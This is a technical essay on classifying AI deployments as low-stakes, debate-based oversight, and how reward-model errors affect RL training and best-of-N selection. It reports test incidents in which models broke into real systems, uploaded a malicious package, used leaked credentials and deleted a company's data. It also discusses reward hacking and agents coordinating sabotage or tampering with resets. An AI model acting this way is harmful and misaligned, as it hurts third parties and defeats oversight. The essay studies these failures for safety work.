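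The definition of an action also matters, and the Institute lists it as an open question. Suppose the developers count each batch of ten steps as one action, with 100 batches in a run. A batch contains at least one bad step about 9.6% of the time. If every bad batch might be as bad as possible, three of them could contain all 30 bad steps, so Z falls to 3. The chance of three or more bad batches is 99.7%. The agent hasn't changed, but the argument for its safety now fails, because a single bad step means assuming that all ten steps in its batch could be bad.

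The assumption that errors are independent is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose one run in ten begins with a misunderstanding that makes 10% of the agent's actions bad, and the agent makes no errors in the other nine. The average error rate is still 1%, but the chance of 30 or more bad actions in a run is about 1 in 10. A system that could choose when to fail could take exactly 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others, which would keep its average at 1% but reach the threshold in a third of runs. That is the highest chance possible with an average of 10 bad actions per run.

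A limit on the error rate within every run would be much better. With a 1% limit, an agent that takes 1,000 actions in a run could make at most 10 errors, which is fewer than 30, however it chose them. But an error rate that holds on average across many runs does not guarantee such a limit.

The main failure the Institute considers is an agent that deliberately causes harm where the judges can't catch it, so that the remaining errors "could then constitute a coordinated set of actions". Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop bad actions from adding up across runs, but the Institute notes in its sketch that an agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike.

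Shared causes also weaken the sketch's final check, which is that developers would use a paper only if it passed several separate debates. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, it would pass all three of three debates one time in a thousand. But if it passes because it appeals to a bias that all the judges share, the second and third debates add almost no protection.

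Marie_DB, a co-author of the sketch, agreed with a critic online that the low-stakes claim "is the weakest part". Marie_DB added that the sketch underplays the risk that people will depart from the planned set-up, for instance if the agent persuades them to change it or tampers with its own retraining. The team spent less time on this claim because it ultimately wants to extend the argument to high-stakes settings. Marie_DB still expects a period in which other controls can handle these problems well enough, with debate helping to catch subtler sabotage.

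### Whether judges catch the worst errors

The Institute also suggests that human judges may make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher, in which case the errors they miss would mostly be harmless. A deployment could then be low-stakes even if the agent could take very harmful actions, because the training signal would catch the severe errors.

Some severe errors may be easier to notice than minor ones. A reader is more likely to notice that a bridge design omits a support than that it uses an outdated symbol. But other severe errors are hard to notice, such as the medication assistant's dangerous answers, which are fluent and confident.

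Judges would also have to be considerably better at catching severe errors than minor ones. Suppose severe errors are a thousandth as common as minor ones but 10,000 times as harmful. If judges miss both kinds at the same rate, the missed severe errors will do ten times as much total harm as the missed minor ones. Judges would have to miss severe errors at a tenth of the rate for minor ones just to make the two totals equal.

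The sketch proposes trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare human judgments with the truth. In fields without known answers, researchers could at least look for known biases. To test the hope about severity, they would also need to report results separately for each level of harm. For example, they could plant 300 minor errors and 300 severe ones in realistic work and count how many of each the judges miss. If judges caught all 300 severe errors, the researchers could be 95% confident that the miss rate for such errors was below about 1%. The planted errors would have to include persuasive ones, since an agent trained to win the judges' approval is likely to produce errors that persuade them. Even a good result in mathematics might not carry over to questions that nobody can check.

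### Tests that turned out not to be low-stakes

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which tests that should have been harmless had real victims. The company's Claude models broke into real systems while being tested on their hacking skills. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. A configuration mistake had left the internet connection open, although the instructions said the model had no internet access. Anyone relying on those instructions would have concluded that nothing outside the test could be harmed and that ρ was close to zero.

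In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

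This behavior was very rare on average. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But when researchers recreated elements of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The average was low mostly because the dangerous circumstances rarely came up. The errors also weren't independent, since four of the six runs were Opus 4.7 attacking the same company.

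The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not identify it until August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously undetected eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological risks. A developer who took k to be the planned time between training runs would have been far too optimistic in both cases.

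The September assessment concluded that the models had behaved badly in the incidents, whereas Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), leaned toward blaming the network configuration alone. The models interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a task. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but attacked about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The assessment still holds that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and it found no coordination between agents or attempts to hide evidence.

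Developers can't assume that a model will be more careful when the stakes turn out to be higher than they thought. Monitors can also misjudge the stakes. Anthropic found that new monitors that read the model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behavior.

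Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, although the challenge concerned a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. In this test, ρ was never close to zero, even with everything configured as planned. The Institute has since changed its practice.

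A deployment can also be low-stakes only because the model can't yet do much damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, and its argument starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low and attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training.

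Such a classification needs an expiry date, because a more capable model can do more damage with one action and needs fewer bad actions to cause a disaster. ρ therefore rises and Z falls even if the error rate stays the same. The safety case sketch has the same weakness, since retraining during deployment could make the agent more capable. It may also be hard to recognize when a classification should expire. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D.

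### A checklist for classifying a deployment

The questions below apply to the whole deployment, including its users, tools and network connections. If nobody can answer one of them with confidence, it is safer to treat the deployment as high-stakes.

1. What is the worst that one output could do, counting its later consequences? If one output could cause unacceptable harm, the deployment is high-stakes and the remaining questions can't change that.
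2. How many bad outputs would it take to cause unacceptable harm if the system chose the worst ones available? Count them in the same units as the error rate.
3. How many outputs will the system produce before someone notices a mistake and retraining corrects it? Use the record of past mistakes where there is one, not the training schedule.
4. Does the limit on errors hold within every run, or only on average? Look for anything that could cause many errors at once, such as a misleading instruction or a bias that all the judges share.
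5. Which barriers keep the harm small, and has anyone tested them in the system as deployed? Trying to reach the internet from inside a supposedly offline test is a better check than reading its configuration.
6. Which changes would make these answers out of date? A more capable model, a new tool or a new group of users should each lead to a new classification.

The medication assistant is high-stakes on the first question if its answers go straight to patients. Having a pharmacist approve every dose could change that, as long as fluent wording doesn't lead the pharmacist to approve the same harmful answers that the reward model ranks too highly.

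## Checking whether the reward model's errors average out

A reward model's errors do damage only if optimization moves the policy toward them. There is a good case that it often doesn't, because random errors mostly cancel and an output that almost never appears has little influence on training.

### Random errors slow learning down

Suppose every score is wrong by 0.1, up or down with equal chance and independently of everything else. Over ten million answers, the errors typically add up to about 316 (0.1 × √10,000,000), or 0.00003 per answer. If the reward model instead rated one style of answer 0.1 too high every time, and the assistant always used that style, the errors would add up to a million.

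Learning can also survive random errors. Take true rewards of 0 or 1, and suppose that noise flips each one with probability p before the learner sees it. The expected score of an output with true reward r is then

$$p(1-r) + (1-p)r = p + (1-2p)\,r.$$

If the flip rate p is below 1/2, better outputs still score higher on average, but every gap in average score is multiplied by 1 − 2p. Dividing a bound on measured regret by 1 − 2p therefore gives a bound on true regret. With 20% of rewards flipped, the Hedge bound for ten million answers rises from 73,600 to about 123,000. *Adversarial Online Learning with noise* (Resler and Mansour, 2018) proves that this growth rate, √(T ln K) divided by 1 − 2p, is the best achievable, and that the learner doesn't need to know p to achieve it. The paper also shows that if the flip rate varies across actions and rounds and the learner can't see it, regret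 can grow in proportion to T.

Most of the evidence on language models comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier accepts or rejects each output, for a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier might be a set of software tests, an answer key or another language model, and like a reward model it can be wrong. Training usually samples several outputs per prompt and reinforces those with a positive advantage, meaning a reward above the average.

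*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this process for a verifier that accepts good outputs at one rate and bad outputs at another. If it accepts good outputs at the higher rate, the probability of a bad output falls toward zero, and noise affects only how long this takes. By this analysis, even training with a verifier that accepts 90% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones would eventually produce an accurate model.

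Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether reward errors average out on simple Python problems. For each group of outputs, they flipped all the test results with probability p. A flip reverses every advantage in the group, so the expected advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one. At noise rates up to 20%, the trained model's average score was within 1 percentage point of the 89% it reached with clean rewards, although the uncertainty at 20% noise allows for a loss of almost 3 points. Performance dropped substantially at 40% noise.

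In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute that noise is this harmless. They re-examined a dataset behind some of the most striking claims, in which every answer was supposed to be wrong, and found that at least 16% were right. Once they removed those, training on wrong answers gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on clean data. They also corrected a sample of database questions in which 62% of the human annotations needed fixing, and found that training on the uncorrected version lowered accuracy by 5–12%. That seems a fairly small loss for so many errors, but unlike a random flip, a wrong entry in an answer key is wrong every time the question comes up.

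### Systematic errors can grow as the policy learns

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) defines random noise as error that depends only on the true reward. Systematic error also depends on the prompt and the output, so a model can learn to trigger it. The error in the running example is systematic by this definition.

A typical reward model gives the same output the same score every time, so scoring an output again won't average out the error. Errors can cancel only across different outputs, and only as long as the policy doesn't learn to favor the ones the reward model overrates.

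An error rate measured before training can hide this. Suppose that 1% of the medication assistant's answers initially contain obvious mistakes, which a verifier always rejects, and 0.001% are fluent and dangerous, which it always accepts. The verifier then accepts only about 0.1% of bad answers. But training removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the fluent ones, so the same verifier, with the same rules, ends up accepting nearly every bad answer that remains.

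Egashira and colleagues produced this kind of failure deliberately. They trained two small models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly but stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write fake code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. In another test, the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one. Accepting close answers only on one side of the correct one lowered the initial error rate but made the final result worse, probably because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

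The direction of an error matters too. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. They could compute exactly which reasons mattered, so they knew the true reward of every explanation. One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited reasons were enough to justify the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, citing eight reasons in one case where three would do. The verifier's score for its explanations reached 0.94, while their true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.87.

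Random errors in reading the explanations only weakened the learning signal, and errors that mostly preserved the ranking of explanations did no harm. The paper recommends checking a verifier before training by measuring how often it prefers the worse of two explanations and whether it tends to score too high. In the original experiments, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage for the same rate of wrong preferences, although the exact size of the damage did not replicate.

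### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why some errors matter more than others. They study a simplified setting for policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training a language model on rewards. Each output $y$ has a feature vector $\phi(y)$, a fixed list of numbers that describes it. The policy gives $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle}$, where $\theta$ holds the trainable parameters. This is a linear softmax policy, and the exponent is the output's logit. There is only one prompt, and training follows the exact gradient of the average score, whereas real training estimates that gradient from samples.

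Let $A_t(y)$ be the advantage of output $y$ at time $t$, meaning its score minus the policy's current average score. The paper's Proposition 1 gives the rate at which the logit changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta_t\rangle = \pi_t(y)A_t(y)\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z\neq y}\pi_t(z)A_t(z)\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle.$$

The first term is the output's effect on itself, and the sum is the effect of outputs that share features with it.

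In this setting, training never lowers the average score. An output that starts below the average therefore stays below it, and its first term always lowers its logit. It won't gain probability unless it shares features with high-scoring outputs. Shang and colleagues call an error on such an output benign, as long as the output isn't the best one. For example, if a reward model scored some dangerous answers 0.4 instead of 0, training would still make the medication assistant less likely to give them, because its average score is about 0.7.

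An error in the reward model can even speed up training. Suppose the best output has reward 1 and probability 5%, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 50%, and the rest have reward −1. The average reward is 0. If the features are perpendicular and of length 1, each output's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The best output's logit grows at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the policy concentrates on the mediocre output, where progress becomes very slow. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre output −1, the average falls to −0.9. The best output's logit then grows at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, while the mediocre one's shrinks. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can shorten training by an arbitrarily large amount when the best output is rare enough.

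Scoring a mediocre output too low becomes harmful if its features are similar enough to those of the best output, because the low score then also holds back the best output.

"Beneficial" here refers to average true reward, not safety. "Ask your pharmacist" may be a mediocre answer to a dosage question, but it is safe. If the reward model underrates it, the assistant could learn to give correct doses but also stop referring users to a pharmacist when it doesn't know the dose and should.

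The most familiar harmful error is a high score for a bad output. A moderately high score can also do harm by making training stall around that output. In the running example, the dangerous answers get the highest score, so only their rarity can make the error benign.

### How long rarity protects the medication assistant

Proposition 2 covers outputs that start out rare. Suppose the scores are wrong only on a set of outputs $\mathcal{Z}$, and compare a policy trained on the scores with one trained on the true rewards from the same starting point. Total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs. This distance stays at or below ε until time T if

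$$\pi_0(\mathcal{Z}) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

where $\pi_0(\mathcal{Z})$ is the initial probability of the set, Δ is the largest error in a score, and B is the length of the longest feature vector. The proof uses the fact that each output's effect on the gradient is proportional to its probability. Rare outputs therefore have little influence even with exact gradients, which take every output into account.

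In the running example, the initial probability of a harmful answer is 0.00001 and Δ is 1. Taking B = 1 and a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the guarantee lasts until

$$T = \frac{1}{10}\ln\frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.00001} = \frac{\ln 2000}{10} \approx 0.76.$$

Making harmful answers rarer extends the guarantee only slowly, because its duration depends on the logarithm of their rarity. If they were a hundred times rarer, the guarantee would last about 1.22 units of time instead of 0.76, and if they were ten thousand times rarer, about 1.68. Doubling the length of the feature vectors would cut it from 0.76 to 0.19.

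For plain gradient ascent with small steps, time is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. At a learning rate of one in a million, 0.76 units of time would be 760,000 steps, but only about 1,900 if the feature vectors have length 20. This conversion doesn't apply directly to common optimizers such as Adam, because they rescale the gradient.

The tolerance is also much too loose for rare harm. A distance of 0.01 allows the share of harmful answers to be up to 1 percentage point higher than under training on the true rewards. Over ten million answers, that could add about 100,000 harmful ones, whereas the base policy would give about 100 in total. The proof contains a tighter limit, under which the probability of the rare set grows by a factor of at most $e^{4B^2T}$. At T = 0.76 this factor is about 21, which still allows about 2,100 harmful answers.

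Both limits cover the worst possible features, so actual growth can be far slower. Suppose the ordinary and harmful classes are each a single output, with perpendicular feature vectors of length 1. Proposition 1 then implies that the harmful share h grows at a rate of $0.6h^2(1-h)^2$. The share would take about 83,000 units of time to double from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. A developer who stopped after even 1,000 units would see almost no change, which is a strong argument that rare errors are often harmless. However, another 83,000 units would take the share from 1 in 50,000 to one half, so a long period without visible change is weak evidence about what happens next.

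### Harmful outputs that resemble good ones

The slow growth depends on harmful answers sharing no features with good ones. Suppose 10% of the assistant's answers are confident and deserve a score of 0.8, while the rest get 0.7, for an average of about 0.71. Suppose also that the harmful answers have exactly the same features as the confident ones, and that these features again have length 1 and are perpendicular to those of the other answers. The harmful answers' high score raises their logit at a rate of 0.00001 × 0.29 = 0.0000029. The confident answers raise it at a rate of 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009, about 3,000 times as fast.

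Even correcting the harmful answers' score to 0 would hardly change this. The policy can't treat outputs with identical features differently, so if it learned to give only confident answers, harmful ones would become ten times as common. Proposition 2 wouldn't reveal this increase, because it compares training on the scores with training on the true rewards, and the increase would occur with both.

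Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for this kind of growth. They divide outputs into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the verifier accepts (H), and ones it rejects (N). Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the logarithm of each group's probability, and let q be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Under exact gradient training, that share grows if and only if

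$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0.$$

When wrong outputs are very rare (q is close to zero), the first term, which Moya and colleagues call "correctness-to-hack leakage", usually determines the result. It is positive when the change that favors correct outputs over rejected ones also favors wrongly accepted outputs over correct ones. For example, if good medical answers are more confident than rejected ones, and dangerous answers are the most confident of all, training toward confidence could increase the dangerous share. But if each group were a single output, and the three outputs had perpendicular feature vectors of length 1, the left side would be 2q − 1. Wrong outputs would then grow as a share of accepted outputs only once they made up more than half of them.

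In experiments, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept any output containing a particular three-token phrase, and repeated this with many phrases. Rare phrases could still spread during training if they tended to appear in correct outputs, but those that tended to appear in wrong outputs became rarer and had no lasting effect.

Real training also involves many prompts, while Shang and colleagues analyze only one. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. At the start, about 13% of the model's accepted outputs were wrong. When every problem had a different wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, it ended at 16% on average, though the median run ended slightly below the starting level. At three times the learning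 rate, the percentage of accepted outputs that were wrong rose by 60 points. When each problem had its own parameters, it no longer mattered whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

For the medication assistant, this suggests that a mistake the reward model overrates for one drug may disappear because the model penalizes the same wording elsewhere. A habit that it overrates for every drug, such as stating a dose without asking the patient's age, is more likely to spread.

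### When it is reasonable to ignore the errors

A developer has good reason to expect little harm if the reward model's errors are close to random, the deployment is low-stakes, optimization is short, and harmful outputs don't share features with outputs that get high rewards.

The developer can test whether the reward model's errors are random by checking whether it consistently overrates particular styles, topics or lengths. This check requires independent judgments of true quality. Moya and colleagues prove that no record of prompts, outputs and verifier decisions, however large, can show whether an accepted output is correct.

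To judge whether training is short enough, the developer can put estimates of rarity, feature length and training time into the formula from Proposition 2. The result is a rough guide for a real neural network. Best-of-N involves no training, so the developer would instead look at how quickly errors become rarer as their size increases.

To check for shared features, the developer needs examples of the harm in question. With a few dozen dangerous answers, written by experts if necessary, the developer can compare the model's internal representations of those answers with its representations of its best answers. The developer can also check whether ordinary answers score above average when they have the traits that the dangerous answers share. The medication assistant is likely to fail this check, since fluency and confidence are also common in good answers.

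## Calculating the effect of choosing the best of many samples

Rare harmful answers can stay rare through a long training run, because each output influences training in proportion to its probability. But if the reward model scores harmful answers highest, best-of-N returns one whenever any appear among the N samples. For a given N, how often this happens depends only on the base policy's probabilities and the reward model's ranking, so we can calculate it exactly.

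### How often a harmful answer wins

In the running example, a single sample is harmful with probability p = 0.00001. All N samples are ordinary with probability $(1-p)^N$, and in every other case a harmful answer has the top score. The system therefore returns a harmful answer with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

| N | Chance of a harmful answer | Expected number in ten million answers |
|---|---|---|
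| 1 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 4 | 0.004% | 400 |
| 64 | 0.064% | 6,400 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 99,500 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 952,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 6.3 million |

When N × p is small, the chance is almost exactly N × p, so doubling the number of samples nearly doubles the harm.

The table assumes that p is the same for every prompt. If all the harmful answers came from the 1% of prompts that ask about dosage, p would be 0.001 for those prompts and zero for the rest. At N = 1,000 the overall rate would be 0.63%, which is lower than in the table, but people who asked about dosage would get a harmful answer 63% of the time.

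Best-of-N sampling can make an output at most N times as likely as it is under the base policy. The system can return an output only if the base policy draws it, and the chance of drawing it at least once in N tries is at most N times its original probability. For a small group of outputs that score higher than a fraction u of the base policy's outputs, the probability increases by a factor of about $N u^{N-1}$, because the other N − 1 samples must all score lower. This factor approaches N for the top-ranked outputs, where u approaches 1.

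Harmful answers at the 99th percentile of scores would be 34 times as common as under the base policy at N = 64, and 37 times as common at N = 100. At N = 1,000 they would be only 0.04 times as common, because the samples would almost always include a higher-scoring output. Harmful answers with a middling score practically disappear by N = 64. Best-of-N therefore works well at filtering out harmful outputs that the reward model ranks low or even fairly high, and fails only for those near the very top.

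### When quality and harm rise together

So far best-of-N has had nothing to gain, because every ordinary answer was equally good. Suppose instead that the true rewards of ordinary answers are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, and that the reward model scores these answers correctly. The best of N ordinary answers then has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2/(N + 1). Harmful answers still have a true reward of 0, so the average true reward is

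$$V(N) = (1-p)^N\left(0.8 - \frac{0.2}{N+1}\right).$$

The average true reward is 0.700 for a single sample and 0.796 at N = 64. It reaches its maximum of about 0.797 at N = 157, then falls slowly to 0.792 at N = 1,000. A developer who could measure true reward perfectly and wanted to maximize its average would choose N = 157. Harmful answers would then be about 157 times as common as with a single sample, rising from 100 to 15,700 in ten million. Even at N = 1,000, with almost 100,000 harmful answers in ten million, the average would be well above that for a single sample.

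The best number of samples changes if a harmful answer loses 10,000 units, because even a second sample then does more harm than good. Going from one sample to two improves the ordinary answers by 0.033 units on average, but it also raises the chance of a harmful answer by 1 in 100,000, which is an expected loss of 0.1 units.

The average can also fall much sooner if bad outputs are less rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs for one prompt. The score gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature that the reward model has learned to reward.

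| Output | Probability under the base policy | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This reward model looks useful because its scores are positively correlated with quality under the base policy, and when two samples differ, it ranks them correctly 92% of the time. Gans uses the example to show that strong optimization in training leads to the bad output, but the same numbers can be used to calculate the effect of best-of-N.

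The bad output wins whenever the base policy draws it, which happens with probability $1-0.98^N$. The mediocre output wins only if all N samples are mediocre, with probability $0.49^N$. The good output wins in all remaining cases. Average quality is therefore

$$V(N) = 0.4 + 0.5\times 0.98^N - 0.3\times 0.49^N.$$

| N | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Average true quality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
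| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.743 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.844 | 0.613 |
| 16 | 72% | 0% | 28% | 0.762 | 0.626 |
| 64 | 27% | 0% | 73% | 0.537 | 0.635 |

Selection helps at first because each extra sample halves the mediocre output's share. The bad output's share initially grows by only about 2 percentage points per sample, but it keeps growing after the mediocre output is almost gone. Average quality peaks at N = 4, and from N = 19 onward it is lower than for a single random sample. The average score rises throughout, so monitoring it would not detect the decline.

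The first part of the table matters most for safety. Between N = 1 and N = 4, average quality rises by 0.1 while the bad output becomes almost four times as common. This would be a good trade if the bad output were merely disappointing, but if it were dangerous, an evaluation based on average quality would favor the more dangerous system.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement of this rise and fall. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected outputs with the smaller models, and checked how the large model scored the winners. The large model's average score fitted the curve

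$$d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}}.$$

The quantity under the root is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of best-of-N from the base policy. The constant α describes the initial gain and β describes the damage from selecting too hard, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

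Their curves show averages, which a harmful class as rare as the one in the running example would barely affect. It would also have little effect on the divergence, which is about 3.2 at N = 64. The 64-fold increase in harmful answers accounts for only about 0.002 of that.

### A regret bound for best-of-N

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves a bound in which the same two effects appear as separate terms. Let C be the comparator's coverage coefficient and ε² the reward model's mean squared error under the base policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, and for large enough N, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* shows that

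$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{BoN}}) \;\lesssim\; \frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

where the symbol ≲ leaves out constant factors. The first term falls with N because more samples are more likely to include something as good as the comparator's output. The second rises because more samples also include more of the rare outputs on which the reward model may be badly wrong. It has a simple explanation. Best-of-N multiplies no probability by more than N, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N, and the change-of-measure inequality then gives $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$.

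If we ignore constants, the running example's mean squared error of 0.00001 gives a rising term of 0.025 at N = 64 and 0.32 at N = 10,000. The actual average error is much smaller, at 0.00064 and 0.095 respectively. With the more realistic mean squared error of 0.01, the rising term is 0.8 at N = 64 and reaches 1, the entire reward scale, at N = 100.

The paper also proves a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors, so a sharper analysis can't remove the rising term in general. For example, suppose the reward model is wrong only about a group of bad outputs with a total probability of 1/N under the base policy. It overrates each of them by $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, which is just enough to rank them first. The mean squared error is then (1/N) × Nε² = ε², as required. With N samples, the base policy draws at least one of these outputs about 63% of the time, and each time the system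 loses about $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ in true reward. If N = 1,000 and the mean squared error is 0.00001, the bad outputs have a total probability of 0.1% and the reward model overrates them by only 0.1. The paper's proof also relies on outputs so rare under the base policy that they appear only when N is large.

N can be chosen to balance the bound's two terms, but this balance concerns average regret and can still let through many rare harmful outputs. If a comparator always gives an answer from the best tenth of the base policy's outputs, C is 10. With the running example's error, and again ignoring constants, the two terms are then equal at N ≈ 690. At that N, about 69,000 of ten million answers would be harmful.

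This comparator also satisfies a stricter condition, called uniform coverage, because it makes no single output more than ten times as likely. Under that condition, the first term shrinks exponentially as N grows, and the suggested N drops to about 58, which would still produce 5,800 harmful answers instead of 100.

Without uniform coverage, best-of-N can also do poorly even on average reward. The paper proves that for any N there are cases where its regret is at least about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, even though the comparator's coverage is good. The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has a regret guarantee proportional to $\varepsilon$. In the running example, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.022 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.003.

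In the paper's experiments, whether choosing the best of many samples raised or lowered accuracy depended on the reward model. The language model Phi-3-Mini generated 8,192 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a reward model selected the one it scored highest. Compared with a single sample, accuracy was 5.6% lower with the smallest reward model and 13.1% higher with the largest.

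### Which kinds of error survive selection

Mean squared error is too coarse to predict what happens at large N, because it doesn't show where in the ranking the errors are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from the ranking itself. Sort the base policy's outputs for a prompt by score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of outputs at position u. All N samples fall below position u with probability $u^N$, so the winner's position has density $N u^{N-1}$. The average true reward of best-of-N is therefore

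$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

At N = 64, 47% of winners come from the top 1% of scores. The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so making the reward model less confident by compressing its highest scores would not change which sample wins, as long as the order stayed the same.

In Gans's example, Q is 0.6 for the lowest 49% of outputs, 0.9 for the next 49% and 0.4 for the top 2%. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can't change direction more often than Q does. Since this Q rises once and then falls, V(N) can have only one peak. In such cases a developer who measures true reward can stop at the first N where another sample no longer raises the average. This rule finds the N with the best average, but in the medication example the rate of harm at that N was 157 times the original rate.

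Gui and colleagues analyze the top of the ranking by assuming that each score is the true reward plus a random error that doesn't depend on the output's quality. A very high score can then come from a good output or a large error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half of all outputs are good, with a true reward of 1, and the other half have a true reward of 0. A score of 10 then requires an error of 9 for a good output and 10 for a bad one. With Gaussian errors, an error of 10 is thousands of times less likely than an error of 9, so an output that scores 10 is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by the same factor for each extra point, the probability that the output is good is the same at every high score. With heavy-tailed errors, such as Student-t errors, an error of 10 is almost as likely as an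 error of 9, so the output is only slightly more likely to be good than bad.

| Type of error | Chance the output is good at score 2 | At score 5 | At score 10 | Best-of-N as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | 99.99% | Keeps improving toward 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | Levels off at 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% | Rises, then returns to 50% |

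For the Student-t case, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 11. With more samples, the system increasingly selects for large errors and eventually does no better than a random sample. The Gaussian case is the most favorable, but even there the remaining shortfall shrinks more slowly than any power of N. Gao and colleagues had already pointed out that independent Gaussian errors alone could not explain the fall they measured.

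Even heavy-tailed errors only bring the system back to the base policy's average, because they are equally common on good and bad outputs. The system can do worse than that when the errors are larger on bad outputs. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 on good outputs and 2 on bad ones. An output that scores 2 is good with probability 67%. At a score of 3 the probability is 45%, and at a score of 5 it is only 1.5%. As N grows, the system returns bad outputs almost every time, although half of the base policy's outputs are good. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, with Gaussian errors, the average true reward approaches that of the outputs whose scores have the largest errors, which can be below the average of a random sample.

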